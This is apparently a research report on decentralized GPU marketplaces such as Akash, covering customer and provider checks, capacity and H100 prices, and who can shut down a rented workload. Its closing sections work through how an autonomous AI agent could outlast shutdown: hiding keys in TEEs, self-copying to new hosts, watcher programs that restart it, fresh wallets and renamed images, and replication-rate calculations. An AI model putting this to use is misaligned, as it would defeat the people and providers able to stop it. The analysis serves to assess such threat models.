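Akash providers can choose their tenants with a whitelist of wallets. A provider that uses one bids only on orders from those wallets. Akash Network's *Reserved Instances* (2024) describes this as a way to reserve machines for a particular customer, and points out two drawbacks. The whitelist applies to all of a provider's machines, and the tenant has to contact the provider to get on it.

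A provider could use the same list for identity checks by verifying a customer privately and then adding the customer's wallet, without having to put the customer's name on the chain. But the list is optional, and a provider that uses it gives up all orders from strangers, which are most of what an open marketplace offers. One provider's identity check also has no effect on other providers.

Providers may care more about what a tenant runs than who the tenant is. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposed tools to help providers block workloads that violate their policies and protect their reputations. The tools would check applications against a community-maintained database of known offensive ones, organized by region, which each provider could edit. The proposal was still a draft in July 2026, with an estimated completion date of 31 December. Akash's roadmap in December did not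 list it.

Such a database would recognize known applications but not the people running them. It would also be harder to use on machines with TEEs, because the provider can't inspect the running program. The roadmap gives 31 October 2026 as the completion date for Akash's project to offer these machines.

### Checks on Akash's providers

Akash asks more of people who supply machines than of those who rent them with a wallet. Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 18 February, apply to Homenode, the programme for home GPU owners. Owners must give a name, email address, password and wallet address. They also declare that they are adults and are not subject to American sanctions, which excludes people from Cuba, Iran and North Korea, among other places. The terms ban false information but don't describe a check of identity documents.

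Overclock Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2026), from the same day, goes a little further by allowing the company to collect "Compliance Data", such as a mailing address and telephone number, for "certain aspects" of the service. The company also collects internet addresses and location information, which could expose a false declaration. The policy does not specify which owners have to supply the Compliance Data.

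Homenode also checks the hardware. Overclock Labs can stop paying an owner and close the account if the machine doesn't match its stated specifications or fails technical tests.

Akash has relied on people to vet providers by hand across its network. Akash Network's *Audited Attributes* describes community providers "vetted by Andy" and asks them to list an email address and a website. *AEP-86* would replace this with five levels of verification. Auditors approved by token holders would examine each provider and record its level on the chain.

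| Level | Evidence of who runs the machines | Main other requirements | Time to answer a critical incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, Permissionless | none | registered and reachable | none set |
| 3, Identified | business registration, ownership of a web domain, or a digital identity credential | officially signed provider software | 72 hours |
| 2, Verified | business registration or digital credential | tests of hardware, network and location; a deposit; 30 days of uptime | 24 hours |
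| 1, Established | business registration or digital credential | 99 percent uptime over 90 days; 98 percent of leases completed | 4 hours |
| 0, Trusted | business registration | an on-site audit; 180 days at Level 1 | 1 hour |

Auditors keep the detailed evidence off the chain and publish only a fingerprint of it with the result. They deposit 1,000 to 100,000 AKT, depending on the highest level they may award. If two auditors' ratings of the same provider differ by more than one level, the chain cancels both ratings and freezes the auditors' deposits until token holders resolve the dispute or 90 days pass.

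Providers at Level 2 and above also put up a deposit, which they can lose for misrepresenting their hardware. At Level 2 it is 50 AKT per GPU, 0.5 per processor core, 0.25 per gigabyte of memory and 2 per terabyte of storage. A server with eight GPUs, 128 virtual cores, 1,000 GB of memory and 10 TB of storage would need

8 × 50 + 128 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.25 + 10 × 2 = 734 AKT

Much of the proposal deals with fake hardware, because a provider controls the machine that reports its own specifications. The operating system can return false data, and a virtual machine can imitate chips that aren't there. The proposal's final check is to run a real workload and measure its speed, since a provider that claims eight A100 GPUs has to deliver the performance of eight. Akash Network's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution* describes a related project that uses the chips' built-in attestation for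 the same purpose.

None of this identifies tenants. A tenant could require a minimum provider level in its order, and the Console would by default show only providers with at least one Level 2 rating. An anonymous provider could still register and bid, but fewer tenants would see it.

It is unclear whether the main network enforces the levels. Overclock Labs billed about 290 hours and $43,900 for developing the system in the second quarter of 2026, and Akash Network's *AEP Support Services* (2026) counted it among the projects nearing completion that quarter. The code appeared on 4 June in an early test release, Akash Network's *akash-network/node v2.1.0-alpha.aep86.0* (2026). But the plan leaves enforcement off during the first phase, and the December roadmap doesn't list the project. Developers wrote the system for the blockchain Akash intends to leave, so they would have to adapt it if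 the marketplace moves to Solana.

The networks' checks focus on providers because of how a lease works. The escrow protects a provider from nonpayment even if the tenant is anonymous, but it doesn't protect a tenant from a provider whose GPU is slower than advertised or whose machine is about to go offline. Tenants therefore have a commercial reason to want checks on providers, while providers' main reason to check tenants is the risk of abuse.

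### Golem, Render and Bittensor

On Golem, a requestor's software creates a cryptographic key, and providers recognize the requestor by the address derived from it. The requestor's and provider's software negotiate directly, so there is no central website where a company could ask for a name. Providers can still reserve wider internet access for jobs that carry an auditor's signature, or for requestors with a certificate from a partner the provider trusts. The signature or certificate means that somebody vouches for the job or the requestor, but it does not prove legal identity. It is unclear whether Golem's current terms add any identity requirement.

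Render works more like an ordinary online service. Artists log in with an OTOY account, so OTOY could refuse a customer even though token payments run on Solana. Artists can't run their own programs on the rendering service, which leaves little room for misuse.

Dispersed lacks that protection, so its identity rules matter more. Its first operators were all in the United States, which suggests that they were at least asked for their location. It is unclear what evidence operators supply or whether Dispersed verifies its customers.

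Bittensor's chain registers miners and validators by their keys but keeps no list of a subnet's customers. The team behind each subnet decides whom to serve, and the chain rewards miners by the same formula whatever the team decides.

It is unclear what identity requirements, if any, Lium and Chutes currently set for customers. Lium's validators test the miners' hardware, not the customers. An identity check would matter more at Lium, which rents out whole machines, than at Chutes, which sells only model output.

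### How ordinary clouds check customers

Large cloud companies have detailed rules about what customers may do. Google (2025), for example, bans illegal activity on its cloud, including by a customer's own users. Such rules let a company act against abuse, but they don't identify the customer. Clouds rely heavily on payment to do that. Akamai, another large cloud company, accepts cards, PayPal and Google Pay, and may test a new card by sending the customer's bank a temporary charge request.

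Large clouds also usually limit new accounts to few or no data-centre GPUs until they approve a higher quota, which gives them a chance to ask questions before renting expensive hardware to a stranger. They have a financial reason for caution because they often bill at the end of the month and can lose a lot of money if the customer doesn't pay.

Smaller companies may check customers only when something looks wrong. The hosting company ServerAstra compares a customer's name, address and country with the billing details, and looks for signs of payment fraud and network abuse. According to its *Customer Verification & Crypto Payment Information Policy* (2026), in force since 5 January, ServerAstra may ask for proof of identity in some cases, and screens customers against sanctions lists where the law requires it. The company's checks also apply to customers who pay in cryptocurrency, which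 it converts through regulated exchanges.

Edge, another cloud network, checks new customers by charging them $2.50, which they receive back as credit. Edge's *Why do we charge for the trial period* explains that the charge is meant to prevent people from opening several accounts. Like Akash when it began requiring a card in November 2025, Edge was protecting its free or cheap trial and had little need to know a customer's legal name.

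Company-run GPU marketplaces can be just as undemanding. Vast.ai, where private owners and data centres rent out GPUs, has long let customers start with an email address and a prepaid balance. TensorDock, a similar company, sets rules of conduct for both customers and GPU suppliers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* covers safety, intellectual property and privacy, with the summary "be excellent to others". On OctaSpace, a peer-to-peer network of GPU owners and customers, users can rent and supply machines from the same account. OctaSpace's *Terms & Conditions* take effect when somebody creates an account or connects a wallet.

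### Decentralization or light checking?

Akash's Console and Console Air lead to the same chain and the same providers. Beauchamp describes Console Air as the same code without the parts that manage a wallet for the customer. Console tenants have accounts and cards on file, while Console Air tenants have only wallets. The machines are equally decentralized in both cases, so decentralization can't explain this difference. The two products differ in how customers pay and whether a company handles their orders.

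These networks do little checking in large part because customers pay in advance. A seller who receives the money first loses little if the customer gives a false name. This is true whether the deposit goes into the company's own account, as it can on Vast.ai, or is locked in escrow, as it can be on Akash. Customers who prepay through a blockchain can also avoid banks, so the seller doesn't even have to learn what a card payment would reveal. But a company-run service can also accept cryptocurrency and still require those customers to identify themselves.

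Decentralization has more effect on who can tighten the rules. When Akash changed its trial in November 2025, one company could impose the card requirement on every trial customer. That company has no such control over people who use the chain directly. Extending an identity check to them would require token holders to change the protocol or providers to adopt the check one by one. A company that runs its own marketplace could introduce the check for all customers at once.

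Akash's developers also have reasons not to want a strict identity check for every tenant. The April 2026 proposal rejects abandoning wallet users because that would suggest a retreat from the network's "permissionless roots". In its review of 2025, Akash Network describes an "Agent-Centric" roadmap and expects autonomous AI agents to replace human engineers as the main buyers of computing. A strict check would exclude these agents unless a person or company vouched for them.

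### The rules by network

The table lists the published checks on each network. For undated instructions, it gives the month in which they were current.

| Network or service | Who faces a check | By whom | At what point | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, direct wallet use | tenant: signature and funds only, no identity check | the chain | when ordering | April 2026 |
| Akash Console, free trial | tenant: email, Google or GitHub account; sources conflict on a card | the website | sign-up | July and August 2026 |
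| Akash Console, paid use | tenant: payment card | the website, through Stripe | when adding funds | April and July 2026 |
| Akash, individual provider | tenant: wallet address, if the provider keeps a whitelist | the provider | before bidding | January 2025 |
| Akash, content moderation | workload: comparison with a database (draft) | the provider | before the workload runs | July 2025; status as of July 2026 |
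| AkashChat | anonymous user: request limits by internet address | the website | during use | August 2025 |
| Akash Homenode | provider: name, email, wallet, declaration on sanctions | Overclock Labs | account creation | February 2026 |
| Akash, provider verification | provider: identity from Level 3 up; enforcement on the main network not established | approved auditors | before receiving a level | June 2026 |
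| Golem | requestor: provider can require a certificate for wider internet access; identity check not established | the provider | before the job starts | current terms not established |
| Render | artist: OTOY account; identity check not established | OTOY | login | current terms not established |
| Dispersed | not established for customers or operators | not established | not established | not established |
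| Bittensor's chain | miner and validator: key and registration; no customer list | the chain | registration | current documentation not established |
| Chutes and Lium, on Bittensor | customer: not established | each subnet's team, if anyone | not established | not established |

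## How much usable compute do these networks hold?

Akash is the best documented of the four networks. In the first quarter of 2026, it had an average of 334 GPUs available, and tenants used 84 of them. Its revenue for those three months would have covered the rent for about six servers of the kind the large example model needs.

### Akash's GPUs and revenue

*Akash*, Javed's review of 2025 on the network's website, reports more than 1,000 GPUs deployed, average GPU utilization of 60 percent, and $3.15 million in customer spending for the year.

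The next quarter was much weaker, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes a report by the research firm Messari. The table shows the change, with "about" marking 2025 figures calculated from the percentage changes TokenPost gives.

| Akash | October to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs available, on average | about 786 | 334 |
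| GPUs in use, on average | about 197 | 84 |
| Active providers, on average | 63 | 58 |
| New leases | about 34,300 | 43,540 |
| Lease revenue | $460,510 | $253,250 |

Akash's revenue fell 45 percent while new leases rose 27 percent, so revenue per new lease dropped from about $13 to about $6. Messari attributes this to many of the new leases being for small, cheap workloads. AI agents may add to the number of small leases. Akash launched a service for starting agents with one click on 26 March, and daily lease counts then grew faster. An agent's program needs no GPU if it gets its model's output from another service, so thousands of agents could rent space on Akash without using much of its GPU capacity.

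The revenue also suggests that many of the GPUs in use were older models or gaming cards. Over the quarter's 2,160 hours, 84 GPUs provide about 181,000 GPU-hours. Even if all the revenue had come from GPU rental, tenants would have paid an average of $1.40 per GPU-hour, well below the rental price of an H100.

### Conflicting figures

TokenPost puts GPU utilization at 33.7 percent, but 84 out of 334 GPUs is 25 percent. The processor figures are also inconsistent, while those for memory and storage agree. Messari may have averaged daily percentages, which can give a different result from dividing one average by another. Both percentages are far below Javed's 60 percent. The last quarter of 2025 also works out to about 25 percent, so either the earlier months must have been much busier or Javed measured utilization differently.

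Javed also reports that customers created 3.1 million deployments in 2025, up 466 percent, and attributes the growth to AI agents that rent machines for short tasks. But new leases rose only 2.2 percent, to 126,025. That is one lease for every 25 deployments, so most deployments never led to any computing. The same review mentions a malicious spam attack in March 2025, which might account for part of the increase in deployments.

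The spending figures are more consistent. Javed (2026) reports in *Akash Network* that total spending since the network began passed $5 million in early 2026. Spending in 2024 and 2025, plus lease revenue in the first quarter of 2026, comes to $4.8 million. That leaves about $0.2 million for the years before 2024, which is plausible because Akash added GPUs only in 2023.

Other publications have garbled this total. Simplify's *Akash Network*, a company profile on a jobs website, presents the $5 million as spending in the first quarter of 2026. Ali's *Akash Runs Real AI Compute. AKT Can't Prove It Captures the Value* (2026) calls the total a "compute-spend record" in its summary, without mentioning that it covers the network's whole history. One opinion piece credits Akash with $11 million for a single quarter of 2025, more than three times what Javed reports for the full year.

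AkashML processes 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to competing model hosts. That load is small enough that 84 GPUs could handle it with a model of moderate size. It comes to about 20,000 tokens a second, or about 230 per GPU, which a GPU can manage when it serves many customers at once.

### Golem, Render and Bittensor

No well-established recent count exists of the GPUs that customers could rent for AI work on Golem, Render or Bittensor. The networks' own figures are poor substitutes. A Golem provider may offer only a CPU. Render measures work in OctaneBench hours, and AI customers can use its rendering cards only if the owners also join Dispersed.

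On Bittensor, one miner's key can represent a single machine, hundreds of GPUs, or a service that needs no GPU, so the number of keys is a poor guide to capacity. Token payments to miners are no better, because the tokens' value depends on investors.

### What reviewers managed to rent

A simple test of a marketplace's GPU count is to try to rent a GPU. The research firm SemiAnalysis did this for the second edition of its GPU cloud ratings, published in November 2025. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Akash Network* that they asked for a single H200, which succeeded the H100 and has more memory, but could get neither that nor an H100. They then requested an RTX 4090, a gaming card, and gave up after a few hours without a bid. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads".

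That verdict is harsher than the evidence supports, since tenants were using about 200 GPUs on Akash that quarter. But the failed requests show that a new customer could not count on getting a particular GPU. Availability has since improved for the H100. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide on Akash's website, lists H100s offered by Akash providers on 3 November 2026 at $2.04 to $3.16 an hour, but does not give the number available.

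GPU.net, another crypto marketplace, advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. In *GPU.net*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel got booking errors for every SXM H100 and H200, the type made for servers with fast links between GPUs. They eventually rented one H100 of the slower-linked PCIe type, in NexGen Cloud's Montreal data centre, and a machine with two smaller L40S GPUs, in Sharon AI's Melbourne data centre. NexGen also rents out GPUs under its own brand, Hyperstack. If marketplaces list other companies' stock, the same GPU can appear in several totals, and adding those totals counts it more than once.

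Nanos, Nishball and Patel write in *Clore* that they had trouble even creating an account on the Clore marketplace, where hobbyists and small cryptocurrency miners rent out their hardware. They also criticize its lack of basic security, reliability, storage and networking.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* rates all three marketplaces "Underperforming". The large conventional hosting companies Hetzner and OVHcloud received the same rating, so decentralization alone doesn't explain it. Vast.ai, which also relies partly on private owners, is one level higher, at Bronze, the lowest level SemiAnalysis recommends. Independent owners can therefore supply a usable service, at least when a company manages the marketplace.

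### Hardware for the large example model

The large example model needs at least seven H100s, but a tenant would normally rent eight, the number in a standard server. The eighth also adds room for each conversation's cache. In a model built like Kimi K2 Thinking, the cache takes about 70 KB per token, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of instructions, documents and earlier steps would need about 7 GB. Eight H100s have 140 GB left after loading the parameters, enough for at most 20 such agents.

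Kimi K2 Thinking, at 594 GB, leaves only 46 GB free on a server with eight H100s. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter. That would require 18 H100s, which in practice means three servers. A single server of newer GPUs with more memory can hold it, but those GPUs cost much more to rent.

The GPUs need fast links as well as memory. Eight H100s can read the 16 GB of parameters for one token in about 0.6 milliseconds, but exchanging partial results takes about another millisecond, even over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a computer, has about a seventh of NVLink's capacity. GMI Cloud, which rents out H100s with either connection, warns of severe bottlenecks when communication-heavy work uses more than two to four PCIe cards. A provider with eight H100s may therefore be unable to run the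 large example model well.

### Splitting a model across the internet

Gaming cards have fast memory but not much of it. An RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 TB a second, more than half the rate of an H100. The large example model would need 16 of these cards, which together would have only 12 GB left for the cache. Few people own 16, so the cards would be in different homes.

With a run of consecutive layers on each card, the first card would send its result, a list of numbers of about 14 KB, to the second, and so on, until the last card sent the chosen token back to the first. If each of these 16 transfers takes 20 milliseconds, then

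time per token = 16 × 20 ms + 16 GB / (1.8 TB/s) ≈ 320 ms + 9 ms = 0.33 seconds

The cards would spend 97 percent of the time waiting for the network. A 500-token answer would take two and three quarter minutes, while the eight-H100 server could in theory generate it in less than a second. Petals, an open-source system from 2022, used this method to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer GPUs over the internet at only about one token a second.

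Several techniques can raise the output. While the second card works on one request, the first can start another, so the chain can serve many users at once. This doesn't speed up a single answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. To speed up a single answer, a small model can predict several tokens ahead, and the large model can check them all in one pass. If three tokens per pass were correct, the chain would generate about nine tokens a second.

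Long prompts are a separate problem for agents. A 10,000-token prompt produces about 143 MB of intermediate results at each transfer. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second takes almost a minute to send that much, before the model generates its first word.

The chain also breaks if any card goes offline. If each home is online 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 16 are online only 85 percent of the time. Spare cards would help, but each would need a copy of the layers it might take over.

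Javed argues that Homenode's machines make computing more resilient because homes in other countries keep working if an attack destroys a data centre. This is true when each home runs a complete model, but not when one model depends on all of them. A single RTX 4090 can hold a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, which may be enough for some agents.

### Training across the internet

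Slow connections hinder training less than inference. In ordinary training, each machine processes different text, calculates how the parameters should change, and shares these changes with the other machines after every step. For a 10-billion-parameter model with 32-bit numbers, that is 40 GB per step. But machines can communicate less often by training separately for many steps and then averaging their results. Inference has no equivalent shortcut because each layer needs the previous layer's output.

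Prime Intellect, which also runs a GPU marketplace, used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across three continents. The machines exchanged results once every 100 steps and compressed them to 8 bits per number, which cut traffic by a factor of 400. Each participant contributed a server with eight H100s, not a home computer, and at most 14 of these servers took part at a time.

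By March 2026, participants in Templar, a Bittensor subnet, had trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the arithmetic in training is

operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of tokens. This gives about 4.8 × 10^23 operations for Covenant-72B. Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^24, or six times as many.

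Decentralized training has therefore come within about a factor of ten of a large open-weight model from 2025. It is still less convenient than training in one place, and Prime Intellect itself used a single cluster of 512 H200s to train its larger INTELLECT-3 in 2025. An agent can download the parameters of an existing model and run it without training its own.

### The bill for one server

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, a server with eight H100s costs $18.80 an hour, or about $41,000 for the quarter. Akash's lease revenue of $253,250 would have paid for about six of these servers.

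That price is the midpoint of a range from $2.00 to $2.70 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. It assumes that the customer pays a quarter of the year's rent in advance, which for eight GPUs is also about $41,000. Customers who rent by the hour usually pay more.

Prices have risen since then. Narahari gives an average of $2.73 an hour on Akash on 3 November 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports almost the same figure for transactions at specialized GPU clouds in mid-October, although the median advertised price was $3.53. By 28 November the H100 price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Amazon's cloud charges much more: IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an update from October 2026, lists an eight-H100 server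 there at $47.76 an hour, prepaid, or $5.97 per GPU.

| Price used | Eight H100s, per hour | Eight H100s, 90 days | Servers that Akash's quarterly revenue would rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $18.80 | $40,600 | 6.2 |
| Akash average, 3 November 2026 | $21.84 | $47,200 | 5.4 |
| Market price, 28 November 2026 | $23.60 | $51,000 | 5.0 |
| Amazon, prepaid, October 2026 | $47.76 | $103,200 | 2.5 |

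The price in the Akash row is the average price of one GPU multiplied by eight, the same method Narahari uses. A tenant would still have to find a provider with eight GPUs available in the same server.

At Akash's November price, an agent would have to earn $524 a day to keep a server to itself. Javed's review of 2025 gives AkashML's price as $2 to $4 per million tokens, so $524 would buy between 131 and 262 million tokens. An agent that uses fewer tokens than that each day saves money by buying output by the token on a server shared with other customers.

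### Akash and the wider GPU market

Companies that specialize in renting out GPUs operate on a much larger scale. SemiAnalysis estimates that the ones it rates highest added almost $400 billion in future contracts between March and November 2025, 80,000 times what customers have ever spent on Akash. A large contract with an AI laboratory can cover 24,000 to 48,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs, each far more powerful than an H100. Akash's 334 GPUs would be about 1 percent of such an order by number.

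GPUs became scarce in early 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, and hourly H100 rentals were sold out from February to April. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the companies it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to come online before August or September.

Yet about three quarters of Akash's GPUs were idle that quarter. Customers short of H100s evidently did not regard them as substitutes, either because they were the wrong type or because the service was not dependable enough. The number of GPUs on Akash also fell by more than half while prices elsewhere rose. One likely reason is that owners of good hardware could sign contracts elsewhere that guaranteed a year's income, which Akash's leases don't do. If so, a shortage reduces what an anonymous tenant can rent just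 when the alternatives are full.

The shortage may now be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut the rent on its GPUs and Anthropic returned some chips. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers believe that some AI startups rented more servers than they needed.

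The H100 had not become cheaper by then, and its price rose 2.1 percent in the week to 28 November. Lower prices for newer GPUs could still bring the H100's price down later, and owners with idle servers would then have more reason to offer them on a marketplace such as Akash.

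## Who can shut down a workload rented on such a network?

Several parties can shut down a workload rented on Akash without on-chain approval. The provider can end it with one command or by turning off the machine. The provider's data centre and internet carrier can also stop it, often without knowing what it is. The company that runs Akash's Console can close the leases of customers who pay by card, but not those of tenants who use their own wallets.

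### The provider

According to Akash Network's *Lease Management*, a provider can end a lease by signing a transaction that closes its bid. The transaction carries one of four reason codes. One code is for an unspecified reason, so the provider does not have to justify its decision.

Closing the bid ends the program and stops the payments, according to Akash Network's *Provider FAQ and Guide*. The tenant can then collect the unused deposit, or reopen bidding and move to another provider.

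Providers can see much of what they host. Their software stores each tenant's manifest, which names the container images, with the tenant's wallet address. They can also read the memory and files of an ordinary container. But the tenant sends the manifest only after the provider has agreed to the lease, so the provider can't check the images beforehand. Akash Network therefore offers providers a script that regularly checks for unwanted images and closes the leases that use them. This suggests that some providers have had tenants they wanted to remove.

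Since June 2026, a tenant can ask for advance notice before a provider closes a lease. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* describes a notice period of between one hour and 30 days, which the two sides agree on before the lease starts. The chain does not let the provider close the lease until the period ends, and the tenant keeps paying the full rate during that time. However, a provider with a court order can still stop the program at any time by deleting the container or unplugging the machine.

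Leases also end without anyone objecting to the workload. Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) says tenants tend to blame the provider when their money has run out or their container has failed. An agent would need to know why its lease ended, because moving to a new host doesn't help if its wallet is empty.

### The data centre and the internet carrier

A data centre can cut a provider's power, and a carrier can stop passing its traffic. Both normally see only how much data the provider's machines exchange and with which addresses. They are usually established companies that a court can easily find, and they can lead investigators to an anonymous provider because they know who pays for the space or the connection.

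There seems to be no well-documented case of a court or police force removing a workload from Akash, Golem, Render or Bittensor, so the best evidence comes from ordinary hosting companies. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Dutch police seized dozens of servers from a data centre in Limburg in October 2026. They belonged to a "bulletproof" host, a company that rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints. The police also obtained information on more than 3,000 customers, so a raid on one host can expose many tenants.

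Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026), in *Tickets to Hide*, studied records that Dutch investigators had copied from another host with a reputation for abuse. The host received 1.3 million complaints in nine years, and only 2.6 percent of them led it to notify the customer responsible. It paid more attention when its own business was in danger. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses involved in spam and other abuse, once listed all of the host's addresses, which kept thousands of people from sending email. Sixty percent of Spamhaus's spam reports led the host to notify customers. It also sent 93 notices after complaints that came through Level 3, a carrier that connected it to other networks.

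An Akash provider could face similar pressure, because its tenants often share its internet addresses and its domain. If one tenant's abuse gets those addresses blocked, the other tenants sharing them are blocked too, so the provider has a commercial reason to remove the abusive tenant.

### The Console, the image registry and the token holders

The company behind the Console manages the wallets of customers who pay by card, so it can close their leases as if it were the tenant. It can't see inside the running containers. If a tenant uses their own wallet, the company would have to ask the provider to stop the workload.

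A registry is a website that stores container images. Its operator can inspect an unencrypted image and delete it. Deletion prevents new machines from downloading the image from that address, but doesn't stop containers that are already running. A tenant can prepare for this by storing copies on several registries or on their own server.

Akash's token holders could vote to change the network's software so that it rejects a particular wallet's transactions. The tenant could then no longer add money to the escrow, and the lease would end when the deposit ran out. This would be slow and weak, since the vote on moving to Solana took a week and a tenant can create a new wallet in seconds.

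| Party | What it can see | Can the law reach it? | What remains after it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | the manifest, the wallet address and the contents of ordinary containers | yes, once someone identifies it | the tenant's deposit and any copies elsewhere |
| Data centre | the machines and their power use | yes | the files on the disks, unless police take them |
| Internet carrier | traffic volumes and addresses | yes | a running program that nobody can contact |
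| Company behind the Console | its own customers' payments and deployment descriptions | yes | leases that tenants pay for from their own wallets |
| Image registry | the image, unless the tenant encrypts it | usually | containers that are already running |
| Token holders | orders and payments on the chain | with difficulty, as a group | the workload, until its deposit runs out |

Workloads on the other networks can be shut down in similar ways. A Golem provider can stop the virtual machine on its own computer. On a Bittensor subnet that rents out machines, the miner can disconnect the hardware, and the subnet's team can close the customer's account.

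### A contract that nobody can delete

A GPU provider can shut down a workload running on its hardware, but nobody has that power over an Ethereum contract without an owner. More than 1,000 volunteers took part in a procedure that permanently removed everyone's power to change the main contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. When the US Treasury later sanctioned the service in 2022, the contracts kept working because nobody could turn them off.

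In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against the Treasury over its sanctions on a cryptocurrency mixer. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the court did not consider the mixer's unchangeable smart contracts to be property under the sanctions law, partly because nobody can exclude others from using them.

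The Fifth Circuit's reasoning in the Tornado Cash ruling would probably not apply to a network whose members keep some control over its services, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. Akash's token holders have that kind of control. Prosecutors can still pursue the people involved, according to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*.

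A contract also stops running if its blockchain shuts down. White reports in *Pudgy Penguins company shuts down its Abstract blockchain* that the company Igloo will close Abstract on 15 December 2026. Abstract held about $76 million in assets when Igloo announced the closure, and users will lose access to anything they leave there. Igloo could decide this alone because it ran the chain, whereas no company runs Ethereum.

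### What a TEE hides from the provider

The provider can stop a program running in a TEE by closing the lease or cutting the power. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a design project about AI agents that carry out a dead person's wishes, Hu and Long (2026) argue that some agents are already beyond human control. They describe agents that pay for their own inference and run in TEEs, "with no human able to reach in and stop them". They are largely right that no human can reach in, unless the provider breaks the hardware's protection.

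Turning off the machine may do more damage to a program in a TEE than to one outside it. If the program's secret keys exist only in the protected memory, they are lost when the machine shuts down, along with access to any money or files they control. To survive a shutdown, an agent has to keep a copy of its keys somewhere else.

A TEE makes it harder for a provider to decide which workloads to stop, because the provider can no longer search the program's memory for stolen data or a known model. The provider can still see the tenant's wallet address, the hardware the program uses, and where its traffic goes. Complaints about spam or attacks usually concern that traffic, so a provider can often act on them without looking inside the TEE.

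For a self-supporting agent, the main benefit of a trusted execution environment (TEE) is protection from theft. In an ordinary container, the provider can copy the agent's wallet key and take its money. With attestation, the agent can check that a new host has a genuine TEE before sending the key there. This makes it safer for the agent to copy itself to strangers' machines, but it limits the choice of machines, since TEEs were still rare on Akash in mid-2026.

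### Restarting on another machine

A single shutdown matters little if the workload soon starts again elsewhere. Qu and colleagues write their condition for persistence, that new copies start faster than others remove them, as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

When this holds, the number of copies tends to grow. To maintain just a fixed number, an agent must still be able to replace each loss quickly.

Chance matters when there are few copies. If removals and new starts happen at random, then for an agent that begins with n copies

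chance of dying out = (λ_takedown / λ_spawn)^n

Suppose each copy lasts 24 hours on average and starts another every 12 hours. This meets the condition, but a population starting with one copy still has a 50 percent chance of eventually dying out. If it starts with ten copies, the chance is about 0.1 percent.

The size of the model limits how fast new copies can start. At 1 gigabit per second, copying the 500 GB of the large example model takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. If an agent has one copy at a time and begins the next download as soon as it loses a host, then

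share of time running = T / (T + R)

Here T is how long the model runs on each host, and R is how long it takes to replace it. The model is running about 96 percent of the time when T is 24 hours, and 47 percent when T is one hour.

A smaller model is much quicker to move. The times in the table include five minutes for finding a provider and starting the container, which is roughly how long this takes on Akash.

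| What the agent has to move | Copying time | Running, if hosts last 24 hours | Running, if hosts last 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large example model, 500 GB | 67 minutes | 95% | 46% |
| 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, 16 GB | 2 minutes | 99.5% | 89% |
| Small example model at 8 bits, 0.5 GB | 4 seconds | 99.6% | 92% |
| Large example model, already stored in the new data centre | 40 seconds | 99.6% | 91% |

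The last row assumes a connection of 100 gigabits per second between the stored copy and the GPUs. An agent could rent disk space in several data centres in advance, which costs far less than renting GPUs. But it would have to guess where GPUs would be available later.

An agent that buys its model's output from another service has even less to move. Its own program and memory may take up less than a gigabyte, so it can restart almost as quickly as the small model. But it depends on the service to keep answering its prompts.

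Something also has to detect the shutdown and rent a new machine, because a stopped program can't restart itself. A second program that is cheap to run could do this from another host, or several copies of the agent could monitor each other. Anyone trying to shut down the agent permanently has to find these programs too.

### What the race depends on

The calculation assumes that there is always another host. Akash averaged 58 active providers in early 2026. Suppose all of them could run the large model, although only some have the hardware, and each refused to take the agent back after removing it. The agent would run out of providers in about two months if each removed it after 24 hours, or in five days if each removed it after one hour. It could use a new wallet and a renamed image each time, so providers would have to recognize it by its behaviour.

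Qu and colleagues argue that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread over many providers and countries. This is plausible for a small model that fits on millions of computers. But the large model has so few suitable hosts on these networks that making copies rare could nearly eliminate them.

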